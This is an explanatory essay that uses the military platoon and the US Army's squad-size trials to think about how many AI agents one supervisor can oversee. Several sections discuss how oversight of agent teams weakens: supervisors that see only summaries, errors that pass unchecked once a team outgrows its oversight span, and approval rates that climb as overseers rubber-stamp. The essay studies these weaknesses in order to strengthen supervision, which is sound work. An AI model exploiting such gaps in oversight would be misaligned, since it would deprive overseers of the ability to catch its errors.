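# What the military platoon suggests about how many AI agents one supervisor can oversee

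## Platoons, span of control and AI agent teams

A platoon is a military unit of roughly 20 to 50 people, made up of two to four squads (called sections in Commonwealth armies) of about 8 to 13 soldiers each. Its leader is usually a lieutenant, a junior officer. An experienced platoon sergeant advises the lieutenant and takes over if the lieutenant can no longer lead. Armies across the world use some version of this arrangement. People who build teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have recently taken an interest in it because they face a problem that looks much the same. They need to know how many agents one person, or one agent in charge of the others, can reliably oversee. The fact that a junior officer can lead 40 soldiers might suggest that one supervisor can oversee 40 agents.

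### Unit size and span of control

A platoon's unit size, the total number of members at all levels, is 20 to 50, but the lieutenant directs only a few subordinates or subordinate units without an intermediary. The number a leader directs this way is called the span of control. The term reflects the idea that a leader has limited time, energy and attention, and that every direct subordinate uses some of it.

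The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-21.8* (2024), the manual for the infantry rifle platoon, lists 39 posts. The headquarters has three people: the platoon leader, the platoon sergeant and a radio operator. Each of the three rifle squads has nine, a squad leader and two fire teams of four. Each fire team has a team leader, a rifleman, an automatic rifleman and a grenadier. The weapons squad also has nine, a squad leader and four pairs of soldiers, two with machine guns and two with Javelin anti-tank missiles.

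The lieutenant gives orders to the four squad leaders. A rifle squad leader passes them to two team leaders, each of whom fights alongside the three soldiers they direct. According to the manual, this extra layer frees the squad leader "to control the entire squad".

| Leader | Number in the platoon | Direct subordinates | Everyone below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon leader | 1 | 6 (four squad leaders, the sergeant, the radio operator) | 38 |
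| Rifle squad leader | 3 | 2 team leaders | 8 |
| Fire team leader | 6 | 3 soldiers | 3 |
| Weapons squad leader | 1 | 4 gunners | 8 |
| Gunner in the weapons squad | 4 | 1 assistant or ammunition handler | 1 |

Nobody in this platoon directs more than six people. The lieutenant directs six, but two of them reduce the lieutenant's work. The sergeant collects the squad leaders' reports on supplies and maintenance, and the radio operator keeps the platoon in touch with its company. Fifteen of the 39 soldiers direct somebody, or sixteen counting the sergeant. Copying the platoon as "one supervisor, 38 agents" would leave out the fourteen other leaders in the table.

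The number of soldiers also varies. A platoon of 39 normally grows to 42 when it deploys, because it takes along a forward observer, who calls in artillery, the observer's radio operator and a medic. A Hungarian rifle platoon has 29 soldiers, eight of them vehicle crew, and an Australian one can reach 40. Some platoons have only 10 people and others have 100, and an Israeli tank platoon is three or four tanks. The number of squads varies much less. Hungary, Germany and India use three in an infantry platoon, while Australian and American platoons have four if the support or weapons squad is counted. If the platoon suggests anything about the limits of a leader's attention, the three or four squads are probably a better guide than the 20 to 50 soldiers. Even that guide calls for some caution, because attention is not the only thing that shapes these units. A German squad, for instance, has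 about as many soldiers as its vehicle has seats.

The American example is changing. Battle Order's *ATP 3-21.8 Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad*, a page in an online archive of military organization, lists a June 2025 version of the manual, which still covers the Army's traditional infantry brigades. The Army plans to replace those brigades, of about 4,500 soldiers each, with mobile ones of about 1,900, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Mobile Brigade Combat Team (MBCT)* (2026). Each rifle squad in the new brigades gets a vehicle with nine seats, so the nine-soldier squad seems likely to remain.

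### Agents, supervising agents and context windows

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so it can carry out a task in many steps. For example, it can open a file, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try again.

Suppose an online shop prints the wrong delivery dates for customers abroad, and the owner gives the repair to three agents. The supervising agent, which programmers often call an orchestrator, splits the work between two subordinate agents, or subagents. The first changes how the database stores times, and the second changes the page that prints the date. Each works alone, tests its part and sends back a short report. The supervising agent then combines the two parts and tells the owner that the fault is fixed.

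Accurate reports from individual agents may not add up to a correct result. If one agent stores universal time and another assumes local time, both can report their work accurately and a customer in Auckland will still see the wrong day. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark of how well one agent manages others, tests for this by scoring only the combined answer, so a supervising agent that faithfully passes on correct reports can still fail. Unlike a lieutenant, the supervising agent must also create its subordinates first, writing their instructions, choosing the model each one runs on and deciding which files each may open. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) sketches a similar military case, in which separate agents plan supply, strikes and intelligence collection, and each produces a sound plan that places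 the same forces somewhere different.

One reason a supervising agent does not look at everything its subordinates did is the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. The owner's request, the program files, the output of every tool and the incoming reports all take up that space, and a full record of several agents' work can easily overflow it. So designers commonly give the supervisor summaries. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), an experiment on agents handling cases under a bank's policy manual, told the supervisor in its instructions that it would see only a subordinate's written report, "not what it saw or did". Splitting cases among agents in this way reduced compliance with the bank's rules. The experiment used two fairly weak models, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4.1 mini, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones, but a better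 model supervising under this design would still see only the report.

The window also affects whether a team is worth having. *OrchBench* (2026), which scores plans for dividing work by running them through a simulator, compared teams with single agents at different window sizes. With a window of 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the team beat the single agent by 0.302 on the quality score, because the single agent had to keep compressing its notes to make room. With 128,000 tokens, the advantage was 0.007. An army can add squad leaders to help an overloaded lieutenant, but it cannot enlarge the lieutenant's memory, as a developer can by choosing a model with a larger window.

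### Productive span and oversight span

There are two limits on how many agents one supervisor can handle, and they can differ widely. The productive span is the number of direct subordinates beyond which adding another no longer improves the result. The oversight span is the largest number of direct subordinates whose serious errors the supervisor can notice and correct in time.

Some invented figures show how adding agents can raise a team's output without raising the supervisor's capacity to check it. If each agent finishes one piece of work an hour and a proper check takes ten minutes, six agents fill the supervisor's hour exactly. Twelve agents finish twice as much, but the supervisor can still check only six pieces an hour. If one piece in twelve contains a serious error that a proper check would catch, the team of six produces one such error every two hours on average, and the supervisor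 catches it. The team of twelve produces one every hour on average, and about half get through. Anyone who counts only finished work will conclude that the larger team is better.

How much this matters depends on how easy errors are to notice. If a program crashes, a supervisor will hear about it even with fifty subordinates. But a wrong delivery date on a page that loads normally may go unnoticed for weeks. In work of that kind, a team can grow well past its oversight span without anyone seeing the results get worse.

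The evidence that oversight weakens in this way comes mostly from studies of people who monitor vehicles, robots and other automation. Richard and colleagues review this evidence and report that performance declines when one operator watches several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure or in cluttered conditions. They also report that more automation tends to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but that operators lose track of the situation and recover less well when the automation fails. In one of their illustrative scenarios, a system constantly reassigns military units, so the number of decisions each officer must watch depends on how fast the system produces them, regardless of how many officers there are. Approval rates rise when the system improves and also when officers get used to clicking yes, so a high approval rate is not enough to tell whether the agents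 are good or supervision is absent. The scenario is a thought experiment, and the paper leaves measuring human supervision to later work.

The measurements of productive span are more direct for language-model agents. In the *OrchBench* simulations, raising the maximum number of agents from 16 to 64 more than doubled the number the plans used but barely changed the scores. The maximum applies to total team size, so this result bounds productive span only loosely. It also does not show how many errors a supervisor would have caught.

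### Comparisons with military command

Some published work confuses a unit's size with its span of control. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) observes that people cannot or should not monitor every agent in a swarm. It suggests that one human might supervise one agent that supervises 50 others, and calls this analogous to span of control in military or corporate structures. In the American platoon, however, the spans are six, two and three from the top down. A chain with spans of one and 50 has as many members as a platoon but lacks its structure, and it moves the whole burden from the person to the single agent in the middle. *OrchVis* (2025), a design for supervising agents through a visual interface, argues that a person's effort grows at least in proportion to the number of groups they coordinate directly, and that a supervising agent can reduce this effort by summarizing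 the details. This is a good argument for an intermediary, but it does not establish how many agents the intermediary can manage, or whether a serious error would still appear in its summaries.

Herding Cats' *The Digital Battle Staff*, an online essay that reads agent systems through Army doctrine, claims that every major technology company building such systems has converged on military command and control, and names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. By the essay's own description, these systems share a lead agent that divides a task and hands out the parts, an arrangement also found in civilian work such as newspaper editing. Herding Cats' companion piece, *The Super-Intelligent Five-Year-Old*, adapts the Army's checklist for analyzing a mission (enemy, terrain, troops, time and so on) to AI work, and warns that scale without doctrine produces exponential cost. The checklist may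 well be useful, but its resemblance to the Army's is not evidence for the warning about how costs grow with team size.

Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) describes work at the Futures Lab of CSIS, a Washington think tank, on agents that take over routine tasks in military headquarters. These agents resemble staff officers, who help a commander decide, so their role is closer to the platoon sergeant's than to the squads'. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) applies the principle of mission command to teams of soldiers and robots. Under this principle, a leader states what subordinates should achieve and leaves the method to them. The paper is about how to give orders, which may affect how many subordinates a leader can manage but does not supply a number.

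As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that organizes AI agents into a full platoon, with squads, team leaders and a second-in-command, and compares it with other arrangements. Before language-model agents were common, *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) built a hierarchy of software agents for wargames with a similar structure. In its illustration, each commander had three managers, and each manager controlled three units on the board.

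*Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI* (Ji, Hyun and Chen, 2026) reports the closest thing to a test of an AI platoon. It evaluates ORCH, a method for organizing agents, on 25 simulated wildfire missions. In the hardest mission, five managers direct 50 workers (25 firefighters, 10 drones, 10 helicopters and 5 bulldozers) and answer to one top manager. Subordinates report up the hierarchy at every step, managers send assignments down, and a subordinate can object to an assignment it cannot carry out. Over 1,000 runs with eight language models, teams with human-designed hierarchies succeeded 53.1% of the time, compared with 6.9% to 13.5% for four earlier methods.

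The headline figure is weak evidence for a platoon's layers of command, because the human-designed hierarchies averaged only 1.2 levels deep. At least 20 of the 25 missions therefore had a single manager directly above the workers, and the figure mostly reflects how ORCH plans and communicates. Ji and colleagues did not vary the span of control on its own. Some missions remove a drone or a helicopter partway through, but none removes a manager, and there is no deputy to take over.

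In experiments on individual parts of command, hierarchy has done worse about as often as it has done better. In the perimeter-defense game in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a team with a central AI commander let intruders through more often than a decentralized team whose members settled competing claims to a task by auction. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) ran more than 20,000 tasks with teams of 4 to 256 agents and found that agents did better when they organized themselves than when they worked in structures people had designed for them.

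In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had five agents write market reports on 43 laptops, once with a manager who could send work back for revision and once with a manager who could only comment. The team whose manager could send work back used 51.5% more tokens, and a panel of models rated its reports slightly less useful, at 4.62 against 4.72 out of 5. The first drafts were equally good under both managers, so the decline happened during revision. Agachan and colleagues attribute this to the task, because a market analysis can't be checked against an answer key, and they expect authority to help where the manager can verify the work. A lieutenant who sends a squad back to a position can usually verify the result by seeing whether the squad got there.

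## Where squad and platoon sizes came from and how armies tested them

Armies that have little else in common divide their infantry into squads of about ten and put a few squads in each platoon. Their agreement is probably little better than a single army's choice as evidence of how many people a leader can direct in a fight, because the history suggests that they mostly copied one another and reacted to the same weapons at about the same time. Better evidence comes from the United States, where the Army spent about 25 years trying out squads of different sizes.

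### From Roman tents to rifle squads

The smallest unit of the Roman army was a group of eight legionaries who shared a tent and a packhorse, according to *Development of the Squad* (Hashim, 2000), a history written for the US Marine Corps. A centurion led a century of 80 to 100 men. *Organization and Equipment of the Infantry Rifle Squad* (Ney, 1965) puts ten men in each tent, under a leader called a decanus. On either account, a century held about ten tent groups, far more than the three or four squads of a modern platoon. But the century went into battle as one body, and the tent groups do not seem to have received separate orders. Hashim thinks the tent group mattered because eight men who lived together could stay close to one another once the fighting broke up into a melee. Rome is therefore an early example of the small, close-knit group, but it does not show how many such groups one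 officer can direct.

In the musket era, European infantry stood shoulder to shoulder in three ranks and fired volleys at an enemy who might be only 50 yards away. The platoon was the smallest group that fired together, and it rarely moved away from its company. Officers kept the men packed tightly partly because frightened soldiers who spread out could run away. Friedrich von Steuben, the Prussian officer who drilled George Washington's army at Valley Forge, instructed captains to divide their companies into squads, but Ney could not determine whether those squads did anything beyond discipline and administration. A platoon leader of the 1770s had no squads to send in different directions, so the name "platoon" is much older than the modern arrangement of one leader directing several squads.

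Accurate rifles, and then machine guns, made it too deadly to fight in a packed line. Soldiers had to spread out and take cover, so an officer could no longer see them all or make himself heard, and someone closer had to lead them. Armies took decades to accept this, which Hashim blames partly on aristocratic officers who could not bear to hand authority to the lower classes. In the American Civil War, a Union drill book divided a company of skirmishers into two platoons and each platoon into two sections, and had the soldiers form groups of four "comrades in battle" who stayed about five paces apart. Emory Upton's drill of 1867 moved infantry in two ranks of four. Hashim counts this as the first American eight-man squad, although the Army came to use it mainly for administration. By 1918 the German army had assault squads of eight men and a non-commissioned officer, which could cover their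 own advance with a light machine gun and change their plan without waiting for orders.

Upton and the Germans are the best case for armies discovering the same squad size independently. Hashim finds that American ideas had little lasting influence in Europe, where armies came to the squad through their own experience, yet the United States and Germany both settled on groups of about eight. But these are only two cases, both armies faced similar weapons, and the match is in the size of the squad, not the platoon.

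Most of the other steps involved borrowing from other forces. Von Steuben was a Prussian, and both sides in the Civil War followed French tactics. When the United States entered the First World War, Colonel Chauncey Baker's mission toured France and England for six weeks to find the best organization for the American force, as Long recounts in *Organising Infantry Part 2* (2015). After the Second World War, American officers wanted a light machine gun like the German one, and in the 1950s many in the Army admired the Marines' fire teams.

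The American platoon of 1918 was organized very differently from the modern one. *Interwar Infantry* (Gudmundsson, 2026) lists ten small elements in it: three teams of hand bombers, three teams with rifle grenades, two squads with automatic rifles and two squads of riflemen. For administration, these were grouped into four specialized sections of 12, 9, 15 and 17 men, or 53 in total. Before going into action, the platoon regrouped its men into two mixed half-platoons, usually under the sergeants who led the larger sections, so a lieutenant with more than 50 soldiers may have had only two groups to direct in a fight. Soon after the war, the Army and the Marine Corps replaced the specialized elements with one standard squad that carried all four kinds of weapon.

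In the Army that squad had eight men. Shortly before the United States entered the Second World War, a committee decided that eight were too few to keep fighting after taking casualties, so the Army went to war with squads of twelve. The *Rifle Squad* chapter of its field manual lists a sergeant in charge, a corporal as his assistant, three men for the automatic rifle and seven riflemen, two of whom served as scouts. Three of these squads and a small command group made up a platoon, according to the chapter *Rifle Platoon*, and the platoon sergeant was already second-in-command.

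### The first trials, 1944 to 1956

During the war, the Marine Corps tested three squad designs at Camp Pendleton in California: a 13-man squad with two automatic rifles, a squad of four three-man groups, and a squad of three four-man groups. In March 1944 it chose the three groups of four, which coped better with casualties and were easier to control. This squad had 13 men including its leader, who directed three of them. The Marines still had this squad when Hashim wrote in 2000, though in sustained combat it had almost never kept its full strength and had usually fought with nine to eleven men.

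*Enhancing Combat Effectiveness* (Karcher, 2002), a thesis written at the Army's staff college, describes how the Army began with a committee at the Infantry Conference, where combat veterans met at Fort Benning, Georgia, in 1946. The committee's 30 to 40 officers took up fourteen questions, and only the squad led to a minority report. Both sides wanted to replace the twelve-man squad because its leader would go forward with the two scouts, get pinned down by enemy fire, and be unable to get back to direct everyone else. That sounds like a problem of where the leader stood as well as how many men he led. The committee concluded that one man, even under favorable conditions, "can control no more than eight men in the field", and it voted 15 to 12 to recommend a squad of nine.

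Eight was the judgment of experienced people, but it also depended on how the Army defined a squad. Its dictionary limited a squad to as many men as a leader could direct easily in the field, which the committee took to mean by voice or hand signals. That ruled out subordinate leaders from the start. The minority wanted squads of seven, paired under a section leader, because they cared about fire and maneuver, a tactic in which one group shoots to keep the enemy down while another moves. Someone has to direct both groups at once, and three junior officers on the committee testified that most wartime squad leaders, especially the replacements, lacked the training to do it.

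The majority at the 1946 conference accepted that a squad would either shoot or move, then added an assistant squad leader to its design. Long, who argues that the conference got nearly everything right, points out that the resulting nine-man squad did well in Korea. Because that squad had a second leader, its record there never really tested whether one man could direct eight by himself.

After the Korean War, the Army began testing squads in the field. In Operation Falcon in 1953, the 18th Airborne Corps tried a squad of eleven and reported that one leader could manage it. Observers from the Infantry School were not convinced. The result is hard to use because Karcher and Hashim disagree about whether this squad had fire teams. If it did, the leader could have worked through two subordinates instead of watching as many as ten people himself.

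Exercise Follow Me, in 1954 and 1955, went to the other extreme with a squad of seven. The squad had too little firepower and could not absorb losses, and its smaller size did not make the leader's job easier. Karcher reports that control got worse because the squad had no assistant leader. Hashim writes that it did have one, but that he was too busy firing his own weapon to help. In both accounts, shrinking the squad left the leader with less help supervising it. Karcher reports that the testers then recommended a squad of nine, while Hashim reports ten.

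The squad was a side question in Exercise Sagebrush, a huge joint exercise with the Air Force in 1955. The 3rd Infantry Division concluded that nine men were too many for one man to control and too few to subdivide, and it asked for a squad of twelve. Hashim does not consider the exercise a scientific test. The Army did not act on any of the three exercises.

The 1956 study by Dean Havron and colleagues was much more careful. They compared ten squad designs, in nine of which a single leader directed everyone else, between three and seven people. In open terrain they found no difference in control. In more restrictive terrain, or when the squad had harder tasks, control fell sharply once the leader directed more than five people, so they recommended five as the maximum. Hashim adds that they felt unable to generalize about leadership, and that they thought one man could direct seven without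 difficulty in open ground and daylight.

Five is the closest the series of American trials came to a measured span of control. It applies to a leader who directs individual soldiers, mostly by shouting and waving, while they move. The effect of terrain suggests that the limit came partly from the difficulty of seeing and hearing people and partly from the difficulty of keeping track of them. Terrain does not block a software supervisor's view of its subordinates, so the figure would not carry over to it even if the trial had been perfect. However, better communication may not raise the human limit by much. In a 2013 report on why the Army wanted an armored vehicle with room for a whole squad, the research organization RAND doubts that even improved radios would let an average squad leader control more than a few soldiers during a difficult operation in complex terrain.

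Havron and colleagues recommended a squad of eleven men, made up of a leader and two fire teams of five. Each team leader directed four men, and the squad leader could direct the squad through the two team leaders. Army headquarters had asked the researchers to include this design. It was the only one with teams, so the study could not show whether a squad of nine or thirteen men divided into teams would have done better. A group in which up to half the men carried automatic rifles hit more targets, but it used a great deal of ammunition and had too few riflemen left to clear enemy positions, so the researchers advised giving automatic rifles to at most one third of the men.

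The Army adopted the eleven-man squad so quickly that Hashim doubts the study had much influence. He gives more credit to J. C. Fry and S. L. A. Marshall, two generals who had been arguing for fire teams. Marshall was famous for his claim that no more than 15 percent of soldiers fired at the enemy, which later turned out to be false.

### The 1961 field trial

Five years later the Army tested squads again, mainly because it was about to issue a new rifle, a new machine gun and a grenade launcher. Its Combat Development Experimentation Center ran the trial at the Hunter Liggett reservation in California. The field work lasted from May 1 to July 21, 1961, according to the center's report on a companion experiment, *Optimum Loading Plans for the M113 Armored Personnel Carrier* (1961). Three platoons carried out tactical exercises by day and night, over varied ground and against live opponents.

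The trial had two rounds. In the first round, the squads within each platoon competed with one another. In the second, each platoon formed three squads using its best design and competed against the other platoons. Karcher describes seven designs.

| Squad | Soldiers | Fire teams | Machine guns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | Two of 4 | 0 | Lost to A2 |
| A2 | 11 | Two of 5 | 0 | Went through to the second round |
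| B1 | 8 | None | 0 | Failed early |
| B2 | 10 | None | 0 | Failed early |
| B3 | 9, later 10 | Two of 4, later 4 and 5 | 1 | Took the place of B1 and B2 in the second round |
| C1 | 11 | Two of 5 | 2 | Won the second round |
| C2 | 11 | Two of 5 | 1 | Lost to C1 |

The two squads without fire teams did so badly that the evaluators had to invent a third design for platoon B. Each had a leader and an assistant. When the squad split up to shoot and move, the leader had to "control directly a portion of the squad personnel" while directing the rest through his assistant. In the squads with fire teams, two team leaders looked after the soldiers, so the squad leader could concentrate on decisions and orders.

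The leader of the ten-man squad seems to have been overwhelmed because he ran one half of the squad in person while he was also responsible for the whole. Size does not explain the failure. The squads without teams had eight and ten men, and the comparable squads with teams had nine and eleven, so the ten-man squad failed although both a smaller and a larger one worked. Weapons do not explain it either, because none of these four squads had a machine gun. The leader may not have had too many direct subordinates. If the squad split evenly, he directed four soldiers and the assistant, and those five people were within the limit that Havron and colleagues had proposed.

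This result is probably more useful than the number eleven to anyone designing a team of agents. A supervising agent that keeps part of the work for itself is in a similar position to those squad leaders, though it would not necessarily fail for the same reason. The trial was also small. By Karcher's account, a single squad seems to have represented each design in the first round, so an unusually good or bad squad leader could have affected the outcome.

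The evaluators had not expected that dividing squads into teams would improve how leaders defended a position. Leaders of undivided squads tended to put everyone in a line, but with two teams they began to place their soldiers in depth, so that the teams could support each other.

Once a two-team squad fell below seven or eight men, its leader had to merge the teams and could no longer have one shoot while the other moved. Squad A1, with nine men, reached that point after one or two casualties, and the evaluators concluded that a squad needed to start with ten to twelve. Machine guns made the problem worse. To keep the guns firing, leaders replaced each lost gunner with a rifleman, and the squad soon ran short of riflemen. The evaluators nevertheless recommended squad C1, which had eleven men in two teams, each with a machine gun.

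Hashim reads the same report differently. He calls it fence-sitting and writes that the testers thought the best squad in theory had a leader, an assistant, one machine gun and six or seven riflemen, without fire teams. He thinks they may have recommended teams because Army doctrine already required a squad that could shoot and move. Long goes further and argues that neither this trial nor the earlier ones disproved the conclusions of 1946. Both readings are hard to reconcile with the early failure of B1 and B2, which Karcher documents in detail. But Karcher assumes that a squad must be able to shoot and move at the same time, and a squad that only ever does one of these may not need team leaders. The Infantry School argued roughly this in 1964, when it proposed a ten-man squad that would form teams only when the situation required them.

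### The Infantry Rifle Unit Study

The most thorough of the American studies began in 1966, during the Vietnam War, and Hashim dates its first part to 1972. Contractors prepared for it by surveying officers and sergeants who had fought in the war. About 75 percent of respondents were satisfied with fire teams, and about 65 percent of the Vietnam veterans preferred a squad of ten to twelve. The researchers then tried to set aside common assumptions about squads and teams by replacing both words with "basic infantry element", which could be any size. During exercises, they used electronic devices to measure the effect of weapons fire.

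The tests did not produce a single number for how many people a leader could control. In some, a leader easily directed five people, and in others a leader managed ten, depending on the mission, the ground and the leader. Groups of six or fewer were easier to control than larger ones, and problems multiplied when one person tried to direct more than eight. Long takes this as confirmation of the 1946 committee's figure of eight. The numbers do agree, but eight was the point where serious trouble began, and leaders in some tests managed more.

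The recommended size of the basic element is also uncertain. Karcher gives it as five to seven men, and Hashim as at least six. Long cites an analysis of the data in which elements of nine performed better than elements of six, and he suspects that the researchers favored the smaller figure because it suited fire teams. If he is right, preconceptions somewhat influenced even the study whose researchers tried hardest to avoid them.

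For whole squads, the researchers compared thirteen men in two teams of six, eleven in two teams of five, and the Army's existing ten-man squad, which had one team of five and one of four. All three did well in field exercises and computer simulations. The thirteen-man squad was the most effective, followed by the eleven-man squad, but thirteen was too expensive according to a cost-benefit analysis. The researchers recommended eleven as the best value for money, and the Army agreed. Two earlier, weaker studies had also favored eleven.

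RAND reported in 2013 that the Army had not carried out another study of the squad on that scale.

### Casualties, vehicles and manpower

The Infantry Rifle Unit Study put average losses in infantry squads at 30 percent, which explains much of the preference for squads of eleven. After such losses, a squad of nine has about six soldiers left, too few to keep two teams going, while a squad of eleven has about eight, just enough. An army that wants eight soldiers working together in the middle of a battle therefore has to start with eleven. Software agents do not need this reserve of extra members. Because of these losses, the sizes in Army manuals also overstate how many soldiers a squad leader is likely to be directing when the work is hardest.

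The need to withstand casualties can outweigh ease of control in the design of a squad. In 1994 Colonel Galen Jackman of the Infantry School proposed a ten-man squad with three teams of three. The squad leader would have directed three people and each team leader two. Karcher rates control in this squad as excellent but thinks that one or two casualties would have wrecked it. The Army did not adopt the design, though it was probably better suited to a leader's attention, so a squad's structure is not necessarily the best arrangement for that purpose.

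Manpower limits, however, have made squads smaller. The Army cut the squad from eleven men to ten in the early 1960s, when it was growing from 14 divisions to 16 and needed soldiers to fill them. The official explanation was that better weapons made up for the missing rifleman. Around 1980, planners designing a heavy division of 18,000 people could give only 9,150 posts to its infantry, armor, cavalry and aviation. They allocated posts from the top down, which left nine men for each mechanized infantry squad.

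A few years later General John Wickham, the Army's chief of staff, asked for a light division of 10,000 soldiers, compared with 17,773 in the previous design. The planners cut the squads in both kinds of division to nine, and Karcher writes that they did not consider how this would affect the squad. RAND calls the squad the "bill-payer" for shrinking larger units. The nine-man squad in today's infantry platoon goes back to this decision. The 1946 squad also had nine men, but for a different reason, and the Army's own trials had repeatedly favored a larger squad. The Army did resist going lower, and a study in the late 1990s rejected seven-man mechanized squads because they would have too little firepower and could not absorb losses.

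Vehicle seating also limited squad size. The Army wanted the Bradley, an armored vehicle introduced in the 1980s, to carry nine soldiers who could get out and fight as a squad. According to RAND, it gave the Bradley the same turret as a cavalry version to save money, and added a bulky anti-tank missile that important members of Congress liked. One general later admitted that without the missile the Army would probably never have got the vehicle. These choices left room for three crew and six passengers. The squad still officially had nine men, but only six could leave the vehicle, too few to form two useful teams. The Bradley was supposed to provide covering fire instead, but it might stay more than a kilometer away while the soldiers moved through woods or broken ground where its gunners could not support them.

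In 1988 the Army rearranged the platoon's three groups of six into two squads of nine. Ten years later it went back to three squads, but of nine men each, although each Bradley could carry only seven passengers. Two of the squads rode in two vehicles each, and the third was scattered across all four. The lieutenant had to stop farther from the enemy so that everyone could get out and find their squad.

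### Evidence about the platoon

The Bradley platoon went from three squads to two and back to three within about a decade. The Army was trying to solve a seating problem, and neither Karcher nor RAND reports that anyone measured how well lieutenants coped with two squads compared with three. RAND notes that two squads weakened the platoon because the lieutenant had fewer units to work with. That is a reason to have at least three squads, but it does not show how many would be too many for one lieutenant.

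The 1961 trial put whole platoons into the field, but every platoon in the second round had three rifle squads so that the evaluators could compare kinds of squad fairly. Nobody in the American trials varied the number of squads under one lieutenant to see when control broke down. The minority of 1946 came closest to raising the question. They proposed a platoon of six small squads, with a section leader over each pair so that the lieutenant would have three sections to direct. Karcher mentions no test of this proposal.

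In its 1961 trial, the US Army Combat Development Experimentation Center found an optimal number of vehicles for a mechanized platoon, which worked best with five armored carriers but could fit into four. Its report on the companion experiment, which worked out how to load those carriers, also describes the platoon the Army was planning for 1965: three rifle squads of ten, a weapons squad of eleven, and a headquarters of three, or 44 soldiers in all. The lieutenant would have directed four squad leaders, the sergeant and a radio operator. The platoon in the 2024 manual has five fewer soldiers, but its lieutenant directs the same six people. In both cases the Army could change the size of the squads without changing the number of people the lieutenant directs.

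The range of 20 to 50 soldiers has even less evidence behind it, because it follows almost entirely from the size of the squad. Two squads of eight and a headquarters of three make 19 people, and four squads of thirteen with the same headquarters make 55. An army that gives each lieutenant two to four squads of roughly eight to thirteen soldiers will have platoons of about 20 to 50, whether or not anyone has asked how many soldiers a lieutenant can lead.

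## Why some leaders can direct more subordinates than others

Interviews that the US Army held with officers in the 1990s suggest that the number of subordinates a leader can direct depends heavily on the work, the people and the orders. Officers and management theorists have usually proposed a span of control of three to six subordinates, but many of the officers interviewed directed more than that without much trouble.

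### Hamilton's rule and Graicunas's count

The British general Ian Hamilton gave an early version of the rule in *The Soul and Body of an Army* (1921), the starting point for Graicunas's *Relationship in Organization* (1937). Hamilton thought that the average brain works best when it handles "from three to six other brains". He reasoned that two experienced subordinates with real responsibility would not give their leader enough to do, three would keep the leader fairly busy, and six would mean a ten-hour day for most people. As a warning, he described a politician who took charge of munitions, gave seventeen subordinates direct access to himself, and nearly died of overwork while everyone waited for his decisions.

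Hamilton wrote that a leader can direct more subordinates when each has less responsibility, so groups should have about three members at the top of an organization and about six at the bottom. A platoon is near the bottom of an army, and the American lieutenant's six direct subordinates fit this rule. A fire team leader is even lower but directs only three people, probably because the leader is also shooting and moving and has less attention to spare.

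*The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* uses a mathematical model to find the hierarchy with the lowest total cost, counting both wages and delays in making decisions. That hierarchy follows Hamilton's pattern, with spans that widen toward the bottom. When wages are left out of the calculation, the best span is the same at every level. Wide spans at the bottom of a company may therefore reflect the cost of managers as much as the number of people they can handle.

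Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, wanted to give the rule a theoretical basis. He thought supervisors underestimated their burden because they counted only their subordinates and ignored the relationships among them. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he deals with each of them alone, which makes two direct relationships. Dick and Harry also deal with each other, and Graicunas counts this twice because what Dick thinks of Harry may differ from what Harry thinks of Dick. Tom may also deal with Dick while Harry is present, or with Harry while Dick is present. Graicunas counts these separately because people behave differently in company, which brings the total to six relationships for two subordinates.

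The same reasoning works for any number of subordinates, n. There are n direct relationships and n(n − 1) cross relationships between subordinates. For the group relationships, each subordinate can meet the supervisor in the company of any selection of the others. The other n − 1 people form 2^(n−1) − 1 such selections, so there are n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships. Adding the three together gives

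n(2^(n−1) + n − 1).

This is 4 × (8 + 3) = 44 for four subordinates, 5 × (16 + 4) = 100 for five, and 8 × (128 + 7) = 1,080 for eight. Graicunas also gave a lower count, in which each pair and each group counts only once.

| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total | Lower count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 | 41 |
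| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 | 78 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 | 283 |

Adding a fifth subordinate more than doubles the number of relationships a supervisor must manage, and Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five direct subordinates and probably only four.

The formula counts possible relationships rather than the work they involve, so a combination of people who meet every day counts the same as one that never meets. By this formula, a teacher with a class of 25 has about 419 million relationships to manage. Teachers cope because almost none of these ever needs their attention.

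Graicunas admitted that he could not give the different kinds of relationship comparable weights. To get from the count to a limit, he assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships. Those are the figures for four subordinates, so his limit of four or five comes almost entirely from the assumption. His other argument was that most people can repeat no more than six digits after hearing them once. But remembering digits for a few seconds is a very different task from supervising people for days or months.

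The count is more useful as a warning about work in which everyone's decisions affect everyone else. Graicunas made exceptions for routine work and for subordinates who have little to do with one another. In the First World War, the general commanding a British infantry division had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. If eight subordinates never need to deal with one another and the leader sees each separately, only eight of the 1,080 relationships remain.

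*V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) makes a similar exception for the lowest level of a business, where workers repeat the same operation and a supervisor can check each person's output figures. It also notes that senior workers often lead without a title, so a foreman who seems to direct a whole workshop alone may have several unofficial team leaders.

### Simon's objection

The political scientist Herbert Simon thought that management theory was full of rules that resembled proverbs (*The Proverbs of Administration*, 1946). "Look before you leap" and "He who hesitates is lost" are both good advice, but they conflict, and neither is any help in deciding when to leap. Simon found the same problem in the rule that a leader should have few direct subordinates, which conflicts with the equally plausible rule that an organization should have as few levels as possible between top and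 bottom.

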